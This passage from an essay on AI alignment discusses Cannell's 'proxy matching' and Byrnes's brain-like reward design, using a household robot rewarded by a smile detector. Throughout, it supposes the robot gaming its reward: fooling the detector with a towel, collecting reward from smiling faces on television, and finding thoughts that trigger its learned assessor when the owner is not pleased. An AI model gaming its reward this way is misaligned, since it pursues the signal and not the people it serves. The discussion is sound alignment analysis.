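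The designers would also need examples of the exploits first. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unanticipated exploits, and that the method repairs a model only after training. If a robot's trigger is fixed, designers could make the repair only in the next generation.

### Handing the reward over to a learned concept

Jacob Cannell, who writes about deep learning and the brain, has suggested that brains use a crude innate detector only to find a better learned one. He used sexual attraction as his example in an exchange with Byrnes under the post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* He argues that the concept of an attractive person is too complex for a small innate circuit, and he agrees with Byrnes that the genome can't point directly to the cortical neurons that will represent that concept.

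The genome could instead provide "dumb simple humanoid shape detectors" and simple detectors for symmetry. During a critical period, the brain would connect the innate drive to neurons in the visual cortex that fire at the same times as these detectors. From then on, the learned concept would take over from the crude detectors. Cannell calls this *proxy matching*.

Byrnes replied that this was close to his own view, and sketched how the brain might do it:

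- The superior colliculus checks whether an image fits a crude template.
- Part of the amygdala learns to predict the result from the cortex's more sophisticated visual signals. This makes it one of Byrnes's thought assessors.
- Both signals go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where they trigger innate reactions.
- As the animal gets older, the learned signal might gain influence while the crude one loses it, and the amygdala might stop learning after a critical period.

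In the household robot, the smile detector would supply the reward for the first month while an assessor learned which of the robot's own concepts coincided with that reward. The designers would then disconnect the detector and let the assessor supply the reward.

This arrangement could go badly wrong if reward also trained the robot's perception. Byrnes's post starts from this danger, which he calls wishful thinking. If beautiful ocean scenes were rewarding to look at and reward shaped vision, a learner would come to see everything as a beautiful ocean scene. He therefore thinks the brain's model of the world learns by predicting its inputs, not by seeking reward.

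Cannell disagreed, pointing out that game-playing programs do well even though they learn to interpret the screen from the score alone. Byrnes answered that the score comes from the game, so a program can't raise it by misreading the screen. An animal that misreads its surroundings may die, and it can't start again as a program can after losing. After the handover, the robot's reward would depend on its own interpretation of the scene, so Byrnes's warning applies to it more directly than the game example does.

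### Is the learned concept harder to fool?

A learned concept is probably harder to fool with crude tricks. A towel can set off the smile detector by fooling one fixed network, but to fool the concept it would have to mislead the robot's whole understanding of the room, including its memory of hanging the towel there. Human infants similarly come to prefer real faces to top-heavy fakes by three months, although that evidence is about looking, not reward.

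The assessor is still a classifier, and it learns from the crude detector's labels. Suppose the smile detector fires 1,000 times in the first month, 900 at the pleased owner and 100 at smiling people on television. The concept "my owner is pleased" matches 900 of these firings, but "a smiling face is in view" matches all 1,000. An assessor trained to fit these labels as closely as possible will learn the second concept, and the robot will keep getting rewards from the television after the handover.

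Cannell raised a similar problem. He doubted that anyone could train an accurate cat detector from a crude detector's labels alone, and suggested that the learner also use its own model of what the world normally looks like. The assessor would then respond only to images that resemble typical examples from the critical period, so it could reject a stuffed animal that would fool the crude detector. This might exclude the towel, which looks nothing like most of the images that fired the smile detector, but it would not exclude television, because a smiling face on a screen looks much like any other.

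The designers could avoid some of these errors by controlling what the robot encounters in the first month. They could remove televisions and photographs from the house and check with the owner whenever the detector fired. The best argument for a handover is that the crude detector would then have to be reliable only for a short, supervised period while the robot was still a poor searcher, whereas a permanent trigger has to stay reliable through a lifetime of searching.

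But after the handover, no fixed detector would correct the assessor. The robot's concepts would keep changing as it learned, and it might find thoughts that trigger the assessor even when the owner isn't pleased. If the designers reconnected the smile detector to correct these errors, the robot would earn points from the towel again.

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell proposes developing brain-like mechanisms for empathy and altruism through repeated tests in simulated worlds. Such tests could check whether a handover had picked out the intended concept, because a simulation's designers can record whether a simulated person is pleased. But simulated people may be much easier to recognise than real ones, so a handover that worked in simulation would still need testing in a real house. Proxy matching remains a hypothesis about brains, and the proposal to use it in machines is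 untested.
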